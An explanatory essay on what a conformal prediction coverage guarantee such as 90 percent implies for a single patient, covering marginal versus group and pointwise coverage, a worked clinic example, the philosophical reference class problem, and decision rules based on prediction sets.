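# What a 90 Percent Coverage Guarantee Means for One Individual's Prediction

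## What a coverage level promises and why one case is a problem

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds a margin of error to a model's predictions. Instead of a single answer, it returns a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers or, for a numerical quantity, a range. The user picks a coverage level in advance, such as 90 percent, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the true answer at least that often. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form of the method in 1998, and Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced its most widely used version, split conformal prediction, in 2002. The method makes few assumptions about the data and works with any model, including neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands. Researchers now apply it to image classifiers, medical diagnosis and the factual claims of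 large language models.

The words "at least that often" refer to an average. Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer, and a clinic can have 90 percent coverage across all its patients but much lower coverage for a particular kind of patient. A patient who receives a list of three possible diagnoses wants to know how likely the list is to include her own disease. Statisticians, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether she can take 90 percent as that probability, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing where the number comes from.

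### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the probability of each of several diagnoses for each patient. The estimates may be badly wrong. The hospital sets aside a calibration set, which consists of n patients with known diagnoses whose records were not used to train the model. A miss occurs when the prediction set leaves out the true answer. The hospital will accept a miss rate of α, so the coverage level is 1 − α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives a recipe that can be summarized in three steps.

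1. Score every calibration patient. The score measures how badly the model did on her, and a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to her true diagnosis. If the model gave it 0.95, her score is 0.05. If the model gave it only 0.10, her score is 0.90.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
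3. For a new patient, go through every possible diagnosis and compute the score she would have if that diagnosis were the true one. Her prediction set consists of every diagnosis whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the calculation in step 2 gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.83. The prediction set then contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. A patient with estimates of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08 for four diagnoses gets a set of two. Another patient, with estimates of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, gets all four, and a patient with an estimate close to 1 for one diagnosis gets only that one. The sets therefore differ in size from patient to patient, but all have the same coverage level attached.

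The "+1" in step 2 accounts for the new patient, who also has a place in the ranking. It matters most when data are scarce. With eight calibration patients and a coverage level of 90 percent, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. The method therefore uses a threshold of infinity, which preserves the guarantee but makes the prediction sets useless, because each one contains every diagnosis.

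For numerical outcomes, such as the fall in blood pressure after a treatment, the usual score is the distance between the model's prediction and the true value. The prediction set is then the prediction plus or minus the threshold. The guarantee holds for other scores too, even poor ones. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise, where the sets contain a random selection of answers but are still large enough to reach the coverage level. A better model and a better score give smaller sets at the same coverage level.

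### Why the ranking gives 90 percent

The proof assumes only that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list. If a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and then opens a children's ward, its new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration patients.

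We can rank the new patient's score, computed with her true diagnosis, together with the 99 calibration scores, assuming for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Her prediction set contains her true diagnosis exactly when her score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This means that at most 89 calibration scores are smaller than hers, so her score is among the 90 smallest of the 100. Since the patients are exchangeable, she is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, and the probability that her set contains her true diagnosis is 90/100.

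For any number n of calibration patients, the same reasoning gives a probability of ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that this is at least 1 − α and at most 1/(n+1) above it. With 500 calibration patients, the threshold is the 451st smallest score and the probability is 451/501, or 90.02 percent. Tied scores can only raise this probability.

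The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, so the method applies widely. It also does not use the patient's age, symptoms or history. Its probabilities come only from the fact that, given 100 people and their scores, each person is equally likely to have arrived last. Suppose that the model does badly on rare presentations, so patients who have one tend to have the worst scores. A doctor who sees that the new patient has a rare presentation can no longer assume that the patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places, and the calculation that produced 90/100 requires that assumption.

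### Marginal, group and pointwise coverage

Three different probabilities go by the name of coverage. Write X for a patient's recorded features, Y for her true diagnosis and C(X) for her prediction set. The ranking argument establishes marginal coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This probability averages over all the patients who might come in, over the diagnoses they might turn out to have, and over the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected (with one particular calibration set, the long-run share may lie somewhat above or below 90 percent). Group coverage fixes a named group G, such as patients under 40, and averages over its members alone:

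P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G)

The vertical bar means "given that". Pointwise coverage fixes the whole record x of one patient:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x)

Pointwise coverage holds the patient's features fixed, but it still averages over the choice of calibration set and the range of diagnoses that people with an identical record may have. It comes much closer than marginal coverage to what a patient has in mind when she asks about her own case.

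Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower her blood pressure, with 95 percent marginal coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as higher coverage among older patients makes up the difference. They write that a patient takes no comfort from knowing that somebody else's very precise prediction balances her own inaccurate one. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a simpler example in which a method errs for 10 percent of men and no women, and its users report an error rate of 5 percent. He remarks that both men and women can be unhappy with that figure.

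Both examples work because marginal coverage is an average of the group coverages, weighted by each group's share of the population. A group's miss rate is highest when all the misses in the population fall within it, so a group that makes up a share w of the population can have a miss rate of at most α/w. At 90 percent coverage, that limit is 20 percent for a group that makes up half of the patients and 50 percent for one that makes up a fifth. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients or less, the guarantee can hold even when the predictions miss for everyone in it. In the blood pressure example, the coverage level is 95 percent, so the predictions can miss for every patient under 25 only if that group makes up at most a twentieth of the patients.

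Uneven coverage also occurs in practice. When the score is the distance between prediction and truth, every patient gets a range of the same width, so outcomes fall outside the range more often for patients whose outcomes vary more. Angelopoulos and Bates report a similar problem with the diagnosis score used above, which produces the smallest sets on average but tends to give hard subgroups too little coverage and easy ones too much. Coverage can also be uneven with language models. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that calibrated a standard conformal method and an adaptive variant on questions about inventions and landmarks together. Both met the target on average across the two topics, but only the adaptive variant came close to conditional coverage, which holds within parts of the data as well as over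 the whole.

The hospital can ensure coverage within groups it names in advance by running step 2 separately for each group. Patients under 40, for example, would get a threshold computed from calibration patients under 40. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each group then has coverage of at least 1 − α. However, each group needs roughly 1/α calibration patients of its own before its sets can exclude anything, and dividing the groups further leaves fewer patients in each.

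### A clinic with 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic has used such a system on 1,000 patients and has since learned every patient's true diagnosis. Call a patient covered if her prediction set contained it. The clinic finds that 900 of the 1,000 are covered, or 90 percent, which matches the promised level. It then splits the patients by presentation and by age. Of the 200 patients with a rare presentation, 140 are covered (70 percent), compared with 760 of the other 800 (95 percent). Of the 500 patients under 40, 480 are covered (96 percent), compared with 420 of the 500 older patients (84 percent).

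One of the 1,000 patients is a 34-year-old woman with a rare presentation. Nineteen others are also under 40 and have a rare presentation. What was the coverage among these 20?

The clinic's figures do not settle it. Here is one way in which the 900 covered patients could be distributed:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare presentation | 0 of 20 (0%) | 140 of 180 (78%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
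| Other presentation | 480 of 480 (100%) | 280 of 320 (88%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| All presentations | 480 of 500 (96%) | 420 of 500 (84%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

And here is another:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare presentation | 20 of 20 (100%) | 120 of 180 (67%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Other presentation | 460 of 480 (96%) | 300 of 320 (94%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
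| All presentations | 480 of 500 (96%) | 420 of 500 (84%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The last row and last column, which contain everything the clinic has reported, are the same in both tables. Yet the system covered none of the 20 young patients with a rare presentation in the first table and all 20 in the second. Any number in between is also possible. If t of the 20 are covered, the other three cells are 140 − t, 480 − t and 280 + t, which are possible counts for every whole number t from 0 to 20.

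The range is so wide because the system missed 20 patients under 40, and exactly 20 patients under 40 have rare presentations, so these could be the same 20 patients. If the system had missed only five patients under 40, it would have covered at least 15 of the 20 with rare presentations. High coverage in a large group therefore guarantees some coverage in a smaller group within it only when the large group has fewer misses than the small group has members.

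An analyst could fill the gap with a guess between 70 and 96 percent by assuming that youth multiplies the odds of being covered by the same factor whether or not the presentation is rare. On the clinic's figures, this gives about 83 percent, or between 16 and 17 of the 20. A doctor may have medical grounds for the assumption, but the reported totals don't support it, since they fit the two tables above equally well.

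The clinic could check its records and count how many of the 20 were covered. If 14 were, that 70 percent would be a better figure for the woman of 34 than any of the others, but it would come from only 20 people, and chance alone could easily have moved it by ten percentage points. She also has a family history of autoimmune disease, takes two medicines and has had the symptoms for a month. Perhaps three of the 20 share the family history, and none of the three takes the same medicines. Matching on more details eventually shrinks the group to her alone. Coverage for one person is either 0 or 100 percent, and nobody can tell which until she is diagnosed.

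### The reference class problem

The difficulty is older than machine learning. John Venn, the English logician, observed in *The Logic of Chance* (1876) that any single thing or event has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and the class of consumptives, which have different death rates. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, gave the reference class problem its name. He wrote in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that finding a probability for an individual event requires first placing it in a reference class, the group whose frequency serves as the probability for one of its members, and that different classes will yield different probabilities.

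Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In the clinic, this advice gives two answers, because the rare presentations and the patients under 40 are both narrower classes than the clinic as a whole, and neither contains the other. Reichenbach conceded that the frequencies in two overlapping classes, such as those in the two tables, do not determine the frequency in their overlap, and that a logician can then only recommend collecting more observations.

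Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main rivals to the frequency theory each face a version of this problem. Many philosophers had taken it as an objection to the frequency theory in particular, because if a probability just is a frequency in a class, a single case has as many probabilities as it has classes. The classical theory counts equally possible cases, and the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical theory, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so "she is under 40" and "she has a rare presentation" may support the hypothesis that she is covered to different degrees. The propensity theory treats probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so someone has to specify whether the set-up is this system applied to a patient of the clinic or to a young patient with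 a rare presentation.

The remaining interpretation is the subjective theory, on which a probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief between 0 and 1. In its most permissive form, the theory avoids the problem because it requires only that the doctor's credences be consistent with one another. But then a credence of 0.02 that the patient is covered is as acceptable as one of 0.98. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should let probability guide her decisions. If the theory adds a substantive rule, such as that credences should match known frequencies, the doctor has to decide which frequencies to use, and the problem returns. Hájek therefore concludes that the problem affects every interpretation informative enough to guide inference and action.

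Hájek proposed treating every probability as conditional from the start. On this view, the woman has no single probability of being covered, only a probability given some description of her: 90 percent given that she is a patient of the clinic, 70 percent given her presentation, and 96 percent given her age. These figures don't contradict one another, and the definitions of marginal, group and pointwise coverage already have the conditional form he recommends. He granted that a practical problem remains, because the doctor must still decide which of these probabilities to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the same point in a medical debate, arguing that calling a patient's probability a credence leaves open which objective facts should constrain it. For the woman of 34, the clinic has no figure for the most obvious one to use, the probability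 given everything the doctor knows about her.

A guarantee of 90 percent coverage among people with exactly her recorded features would supply that figure. Vovk proved that no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data and still give useful prediction sets, except for records common enough to recur exactly. For all other records, numerical ranges would have to be infinitely long on average, and lists of diagnoses would have to include each possible diagnosis, however unlikely, at least 90 percent of the time.

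So anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about the 34-year-old woman must add something to the 90 percent, and five views compete over what to add or whether to draw no conclusion. The first is that the coverage level describes the procedure's long-run performance and gives no probability that any single prediction set contains the truth. The second allows the level to serve as a degree of belief about one case, provided that no relevant fact has been ignored, such as her membership of a recognisable group with consistently lower coverage. Some computer scientists would instead keep refining the groups until no available test can detect an error in any of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that this reduces the problem over many predictions but does not solve it for one individual. The fourth view is that a statement about one person needs a model of that person,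 with assumptions strong enough to apply to her what doctors have learned from patients who differ from her. The fifth, which is moral and legal, holds that a person facing a serious decision is owed a judgment on her own case, whatever the frequencies in her groups.

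## The view that the level describes the procedure and not the case

On this view, a coverage level describes how often a method succeeds over many uses. The clinic's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 90 percent of patients, but this implies nothing about the probability that the 34-year-old woman's list contains hers. Richard von Mises and Jerzy Neyman reached this position through different arguments, decades before conformal prediction existed.

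### Von Mises and Neyman

Von Mises, an applied mathematician, defined a probability as the value that a relative frequency approaches in a long series of similar events. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he wrote that the theory's only aim is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or attributes that occur in a large population. His usual example was life insurance. Among insured men of forty-one who live in one country and avoid dangerous jobs, the share who die within the year is a probability that belongs to the class. He held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one of these men, however much anyone knows about his health. Yap, in an article on what von Mises can offer teachers, notes that insurers and doctors commonly use a population's death rate to estimate a probability of death. Von Mises accepted this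 as long as the probability was attributed to the population.

Von Mises supported his position with a version of the reference class problem. Mr. X's chance of dying depends on whether one counts him among people over forty, men over forty or male smokers over forty. If one keeps narrowing the class, it eventually contains only Mr. X, for whom there is no long-run frequency. This argument shows only that Mr. X's probability depends on how one describes him, which Hájek accepts while still speaking of a person's probability under a description. To conclude that such talk is meaningless, one also needs von Mises's definition of probability, which already assumes that individuals have no probabilities.

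Neyman, a Polish statistician, introduced the confidence interval in the 1930s. A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a rule whose ranges contain an unknown quantity in a stated share of repeated experiments. Neyman treated that share as a property of the rule. Before the data arrive, a 95 percent rule has a 95 percent probability of producing a range that contains the quantity. Afterwards the range has definite endpoints and either contains the quantity or doesn't. A scientist who follows the rule throughout her career will seldom be wrong, and she doesn't need to judge which of her statements are wrong.

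Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, discusses a case from particle physics in which a rule with 95 percent coverage can produce a statement known to be false. A physicist measures a quantity that cannot be negative, using an instrument whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1. Whatever the true value, the statement "it is at most the reading plus 1.64" is true in 95 percent of experiments. A reading of −2 gives a limit of −0.36, so the physicist knows the statement is false. Neyman calculated coverage over all the readings the experiment might have produced, so on his account the coverage is still 95 percent and this experiment is one of the other 5 percent. His rival Ronald Fisher wanted to calculate it only over readings recognisably like the one that occurred.

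Conformal prediction can produce the same situation. With the hospital's threshold of 0.83, a diagnosis goes on the list only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.17. If there were seven possible diagnoses and the model gave each about 0.14, the patient's list would be empty. That list could not contain the right diagnosis, even though the method that produced it has 90 percent coverage.

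A patient also has her disease before the hospital computes her set, so the set is right or wrong as soon as it is computed. Neyman's remark applies less clearly when the outcome has not happened yet, as with a drug's effect on her blood pressure. Von Mises's position also covers that case because it does not depend on whether the outcome is already settled.

### Recht's criticism of conformal prediction

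Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar case against conformal prediction in a series of 2024 blog posts. Jessica Hullman's post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* summarised his criticisms and answered them. In the discussion below it, Hullman quotes his complaint that the guarantees mislead by conflating "the probability the algorithm is correct with the probability the prediction is correct".

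A deliberately useless algorithm illustrates the difference by rolling a ten-sided die for each patient. It lists every possible diagnosis on a roll of 1 to 9 and none on a 10. The algorithm is right 90 percent of the time for the whole population, every group and every individual record, so it even has pointwise coverage. Vovk's proof, which concerns useful prediction sets, does not rule it out. Yet once the die has landed, the list is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and anyone can tell which by looking at it.

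Recht also complained that researchers care more about having a guarantee than about whether the prediction sets are useful. One can guarantee 95 percent coverage with only two data points, because the guarantee places no limit on the width of the range. He also objected that acting on predictions changes the population and so breaks exchangeability. For example, if a clinic treats patients differently because of their prediction sets, the patients it sees next year may no longer resemble those in its calibration set.

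Hullman accepted these limitations. She noted that people have long made the same complaint about confidence intervals, whose guarantee applies to the method when users want one about the interval. She thought a conformal set might mislead some people more, since it concerns one specific instance even when the guarantee is based on nothing specific to that instance. But she disagreed with Recht about what follows from these limitations. No method captures all the uncertainty in a decision, so in her view one cannot reject prediction sets without asking how people use them and what they would use otherwise. In a follow-up, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), she wrote that she often finds value in quantifying uncertainty, however incompletely, instead of giving only a single best estimate.

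### Whom the level serves

If the level describes only the procedure, it is most useful to someone who bears the total of many outcomes. The economist Ludwig von Mises, Richard's brother, gave an example in *Human Action*. A box holds ten tickets, each with a different man's name, and the man whose ticket is drawn must pay 100 dollars. An insurer who covers all ten men for ten dollars each collects 100 dollars and pays out 100, no matter who loses. An insurer who covers only one man at that price is gambling, because he will either gain ten dollars or lose ninety. Each man's chance of losing is one in ten in both cases, but only the insurer who covers all ten knows in advance how much he will pay out.

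A lender that applies one model to 50,000 applicants is in nearly the same position as the insurer of all ten men. At 90 percent coverage, it can expect about 5,000 misses and set money aside for them without knowing which applicants they will be. A hospital can plan its follow-up appointments in the same way. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses a related idea to explain why statistical formulas have outperformed expert judgment in studies since the 1920s, a finding that the psychologist Paul Meehl made famous. It argues that this is partly because the studies evaluate individual predictions and decisions only on average. An average is more useful to an institution, which bears the total of its errors, than to a patient concerned with a single prediction.

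Even a hospital with unlimited patients does not get exactly the promised 90 percent, because it typically collects one calibration set and applies the resulting threshold to everyone. John Cherian calculated the effect in *On conformal prediction*, a reply to Recht. By his formulas, with 100 calibration cases and a 90 percent target, taking the 90th smallest score as the threshold would give average coverage of 89.1 percent, and the conformal correction, which takes the 91st, raises this to 90.1 percent. But the coverage from a single calibration set varies around the average with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A hospital's coverage could easily be 87 or 93 percent, and it will stay there as long as the hospital keeps the same threshold and sees the same kinds of patients.

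With 10,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points. Cherian concludes that the correction is most valuable for extreme coverage levels and small calibration sets, and that the method's real contribution comes from the choice of score and from testing the model on data held back from training. The guarantee averages over many hospitals, each with a different calibration set, as well as over cases, so any one hospital's long-run coverage can differ slightly from the guaranteed level.

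### Peirce's two packs of cards

If frequencies matter only to people who face many cases, a person who faces one case should have no use for them. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held a frequency theory himself, but he saw that this conclusion is hard to accept. In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), he imagined a man who must draw a single card from one of two packs. One pack contains 25 red cards and one black card, and the other contains 25 black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black one eternal suffering. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the man should choose the mostly red pack.

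Peirce's own theory gave the man no reason to choose the mostly red pack. Peirce held that a probability belongs to a kind of inference and is the share of cases in which inferences of that kind lead from truth to truth. A single inference is either right or wrong. If the man chooses that pack and draws the black card, he can say that he acted in accordance with reason, but that would only show that his reason was worthless to him. If he draws a red card, he can only call it a happy accident.

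Peirce argued that the puzzle also applies to people who make many decisions over a lifetime, because a lifetime still contains a finite number of risks and nobody can be certain that the results will match the probabilities. He added that every insurance company must eventually suffer a run of losses that ruins it. The man with the cards therefore differs only in degree from everyone else, including a lender with 50,000 applicants.

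Peirce's solution was that logic requires people to care about more than their own fate. Someone who identifies with the interests of an unlimited community has a reason to follow the probabilities, because the community will do better if its members follow them. He even said that a man who would not sacrifice his own soul to save the whole world is illogical in all his inferences. The man with the cards can be logical without such heroism if he sees that a person who cared equally about everyone in such situations would choose the mostly red pack, and imitates that person.

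Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, found this answer incredible. He wrote that, faced with torture, he would choose the better pack mainly to avoid being tortured himself. He also noted that if expected success in the long run were the reason for following probabilities, that reason should grow much weaker for a person near the end of life with few choices left. Reichenbach's suggestion that a single-case probability is a fictitious transfer of the long-run frequency did not satisfy him either, because the man choosing a pack wants happiness this time and gains nothing from a fact about a series he will never see. Putnam concluded that people have a primitive obligation to be reasonable, which he could not derive from anything else.

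Peirce later changed his emphasis. In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), he held that a person needs to know that a ratio would hold in the long run if nothing relevant changed, not that his own future experience will show it. A pack of cards can have that property even if only one person ever draws from it. This gives the person drawing a fact about his own situation to rely on, although one can still ask why it should guide a single draw.

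Neither Peirce nor Putnam fully justifies the choice of pack, but both are surely right about which one to choose. It is therefore very hard to defend the strict form of the procedure view, that a frequency is no guide at all to a single case.

The weaker claim, that a coverage level does not automatically carry over to a case, is compatible with the puzzle. The man knows what is in each pack but nothing that distinguishes his card from the others. If he could see that the card he would draw from the mostly red pack had a bent corner, and knew that the black cards in these packs were usually the bent ones, he would no longer rely on the 25 in 26 chance of drawing red. Putnam allows for this by saying that one should expect what is probable unless one knows of some respect in which the case is atypical. The clinic's doctor knows of one, since she can see that her patient has a rare presentation.

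### A biopsy decision for 1,000 patients

The marginal figure can also mislead an institution that cares only about its total costs. Suppose none of the clinic's 1,000 prediction sets lists melanoma and every miss is a melanoma. Of the 100 melanomas, 60 are among the 200 patients with a rare presentation and 40 are among the other 800. A biopsy costs 8 units and always detects a melanoma, while a missed melanoma costs 100 units, which might combine money with harm to the patient. A biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of melanoma exceeds 8/100, or 8 percent.

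If the clinic knows only the marginal miss rate of 10 percent, it should biopsy everyone, at a cost of 8,000. If it also knows the miss rate for each presentation, it can reduce the expected cost to 5,600. It should biopsy the 200 patients with rare presentations, whose miss rate is 30 percent, at a cost of 200 × 8 = 1,600. It should not biopsy the others, whose miss rate is 5 percent, and their 40 expected undetected melanomas cost 4,000.

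The clinic could also use age, or combine age and presentation if it counted the misses in each of the four cells. The combined result would depend on which of the two possible tables was true, that is, whether the system covered none or all of the 20 young patients with a rare presentation.

| Miss rates the clinic uses | Patients biopsied | Melanomas undetected | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
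| Marginal only | 1,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| By age | 500 | 20 | 6,000 |
| By presentation | 200 | 40 | 5,600 |
| By both, if none of the 20 were covered | 520 | 0 | 4,160 |
| By both, if all 20 were covered | 180 | 40 | 5,440 |

If the clinic knows the miss rates accurately, finer groups never raise the expected loss in such a calculation, because the clinic can always ignore the extra detail. A defender of the procedure view can accept this, since the 30 percent is also a long-run frequency, the miss rate of the same procedure when used only on patients with rare presentations. The clinic can act on it without assigning a probability to any individual. But the defender then has no reason to treat the marginal figure as special, and has to decide which of the narrower frequencies to use. These conflict for the woman of 34. The expected loss without a biopsy is 30 based on her presentation but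 only 4 based on her age, and the loss from a biopsy is 8.

### Rules for deciding from a prediction set

A decision-maker often has a prediction set and a coverage level but no table of miss rates. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision-makers' goals murky. Several researchers have since tried to work out which decisions a guarantee justifies.

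The simplest rule is to consider the worst outcome in the set for each possible action and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the biopsy example, this rule leads to disaster. No list includes melanoma, so declining a biopsy costs nothing in any listed case and having one costs 8. The clinic would biopsy nobody and pay 10,000. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct the rule by adding a charge for what might happen outside the set. They prove that an action's worst possible expected loss is

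worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts as zero if the worst loss outside is smaller than the worst loss inside. For declining a biopsy, this gives 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. A biopsy costs 8 whether or not the set contains the truth, so the rule recommends biopsying everyone, which is the best that the clinic can do with the marginal figure.

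The formula's penalty for a possible miss uses a probability of α for every patient, so it gives a valid worst case for a particular patient only if her own miss probability is no higher than α. Wang and Dobriban therefore derive their rule under the assumption of pointwise coverage. They acknowledge that this is generally impossible when the recorded features are continuous, and they apply the rule to sets with marginal coverage. In their tests on medical diagnosis and safety-critical decisions, the method still made fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives, especially when errors outside the set led to large losses. This is evidence that the method works well on average over the test cases, but it does not restore the worst-case bound for a particular patient. For a patient with a rare presentation, the penalty would be 30 if the formula used her group's actual miss rate instead of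 α.

Wang and Dobriban also ask which prediction sets would lead to the best decisions. In the ideal version of their problem, the coverage level can differ from patient to patient, and only the average has to reach 1 − α. The best design puts coverage where it reduces the total loss most. The institution might deliberately give one patient 99 percent coverage and another 75 percent.

Marginal coverage is enough for some goals. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, describe earlier work by Kiyani and colleagues on a decision-maker who wants to promise each case a minimum benefit and break that promise in at most a share α of all cases. For this decision-maker, choosing the action whose worst outcome within the prediction set is best is optimal under marginal coverage. The goal is an average over cases, so who the exceptions are and how badly they fare do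 not affect whether it is met.

Marginal coverage can fail when the action affects the outcome, the problem Zheng and Jin study. Suppose there are two drugs and 1,000 patients, with a predicted range for each patient's response to each drug. Each drug's ranges are wrong for 100 patients, so each drug has 90 percent coverage. A doctor gives every patient the drug whose range has the better worst case. This rule favors ranges that are too optimistic, so she could give the first drug to all 100 patients whose range for it is wrong, and the second drug to a different 100 whose range for that drug is wrong. Then 200 of the 1,000 ranges she relied on are wrong, and their coverage is only 80 percent.

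Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage of the outcome that follows from the action actually chosen. They prove that choosing the action with the best worst case is optimal under this requirement, for the same kind of goal that Kiyani and colleagues studied. In simulations and a real email-marketing experiment, their method gave higher utility than existing approaches while keeping its coverage. That coverage is still averaged over all patients, so the requirement is much weaker than pointwise coverage.

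They also mention work by Zhu and colleagues on coverage conditional on the action, which for the clinic would mean coverage among the patients it decides not to biopsy. If that coverage is above 92 percent, not biopsying these patients costs less in total than biopsying them all. In the plan based on presentation, it is 95 percent. A clinic that wants to check such a plan therefore needs more than the marginal coverage, but it doesn't need a guarantee for every record.

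### When mistakes can be corrected

Recht doubted that coverage matters much for decisions. Hullman reports his argument that if there are several chances to correct a mistake, it hardly matters whether the prediction bands were right. A decision maker could then act on the single best prediction, act again if it fails, and still make nearly optimal decisions.

The biopsy example shows when this is true. Suppose a follow-up visit catches most missed melanomas early, so the loss from a miss is 20 instead of 100. A biopsy is then worthwhile only if the probability of melanoma exceeds 40 percent. Neither the marginal miss rate nor the rate for any age group or presentation is that high, so the clinic would biopsy nobody using any of these figures. The only exception would be the 20 young patients with a rare presentation, if the system had missed all of them.

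A single prediction also doesn't show how far off it might be. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, argue that planners therefore can't judge which errors to protect against, and they use conformal scores to estimate how large the errors might be. In a case study of an online grocer's inventory, their approach improved reliability and reduced costs. In a synthetic benchmark, however, it did much better than two other cautious methods but only came close to matching the performance of simply acting on the forecast. This last result gives Recht's claim some support for routine decisions.

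Hullman replied with the example of a doctor who uses a neural network to diagnose a skin condition. The doctor can revise the treatment later, but she still has to decide what to do at each point. If she is hurried, a list of several diagnoses may remind her of one she would have overlooked. Hullman acknowledged that the list might also distract her with conditions that don't apply.

In a comment on Hullman's post, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, wrote that expected values may work well enough for someone who makes a sequence of low-stakes decisions and can keep adapting. He said uncertainty matters much more for one big decision with little possibility of adapting, and he did not think that single predictions could yield nearly optimal decisions. His example was a forecast that a candidate will receive 49 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points.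 Reporting only that the candidate will lose would leave out the chance of winning, which is about 37 percent if the errors are normally distributed.

Another commenter thought that many medical decisions leave little room for correction. After a wrong diagnosis, the patient and her doctor will still have choices, but usually worse ones than they had at the start.

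## The view that the level applies to a case when no relevant fact is left out

The man in Peirce's puzzle can rely on the odds because he knows nothing that sets his card apart from the others. The second view of coverage levels generalizes this reasoning, so a patient may take 90 percent as the probability that her list contains her disease if neither she nor her doctor knows anything about her case that would change the figure. A patient with nothing unusual in her record might meet this condition, but the 34-year-old woman doesn't, because her presentation is rare. It is difficult to decide which facts are relevant.

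### Direct inference and the narrowest class

In philosophy, direct inference is the step from a frequency in a group to a probability for one member. Thorn gives an example in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*: if 5 percent of dogs have fleas and Flint is a dog, one may infer that Flint has fleas with probability 0.05. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors routinely reason this way. Likewise, if 90 percent of prediction sets contain the true diagnosis and this patient's list is a prediction set, one may conclude with credence 0.9 that her list contains her disease.

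Further information can defeat the inference even when both premises are true. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn restates this advice as a rule that an inference from a class fails if one knows a different frequency for a smaller class inside it that also contains the individual. For a patient with a rare presentation, the clinic's 70 percent coverage for such presentations therefore defeats the inference from its 90 percent coverage for all patients.

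Taken literally, this rule would defeat every direct inference. The narrowest class that contains Flint is Flint alone, and the frequency there is either 0 or 1. One can also make up a class to get any answer. Thorn's example is the class made up of Flint and all dachshunds that die before twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve. The clinic could likewise group a new patient with the 100 earlier patients whose lists missed, and at most one of the 101 lists in that group would be right.

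Thorn excludes such classes by asking why direct inference is reasonable. Direct inference assumes that the individual is as likely to have the property as a randomly drawn member, which makes sense only if nothing we know sets the individual apart from the other members in a relevant way. In the made-up class, we already know that every dog except Flint dies young. The ranking argument for conformal prediction depends on a similar assumption about the new patient.

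A class can also mislead when nobody has rigged it. Suppose at least 90 percent of birds can fly and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. Then at least 9/11, or about 82 percent, of birds and sea tortoises combined can fly. Herman is a sea tortoise, so he belongs to this class. But even someone who knew nothing about sea tortoises shouldn't give him an 82 percent chance of flying, because that figure comes entirely from the birds. Similarly, suppose a hospital sees ten times as many adults as children, tests its system only on adults, and finds 90 percent coverage. It can correctly calculate that coverage is at least about 82 percent for adults and children combined, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to a child, because the test provides no information about children.

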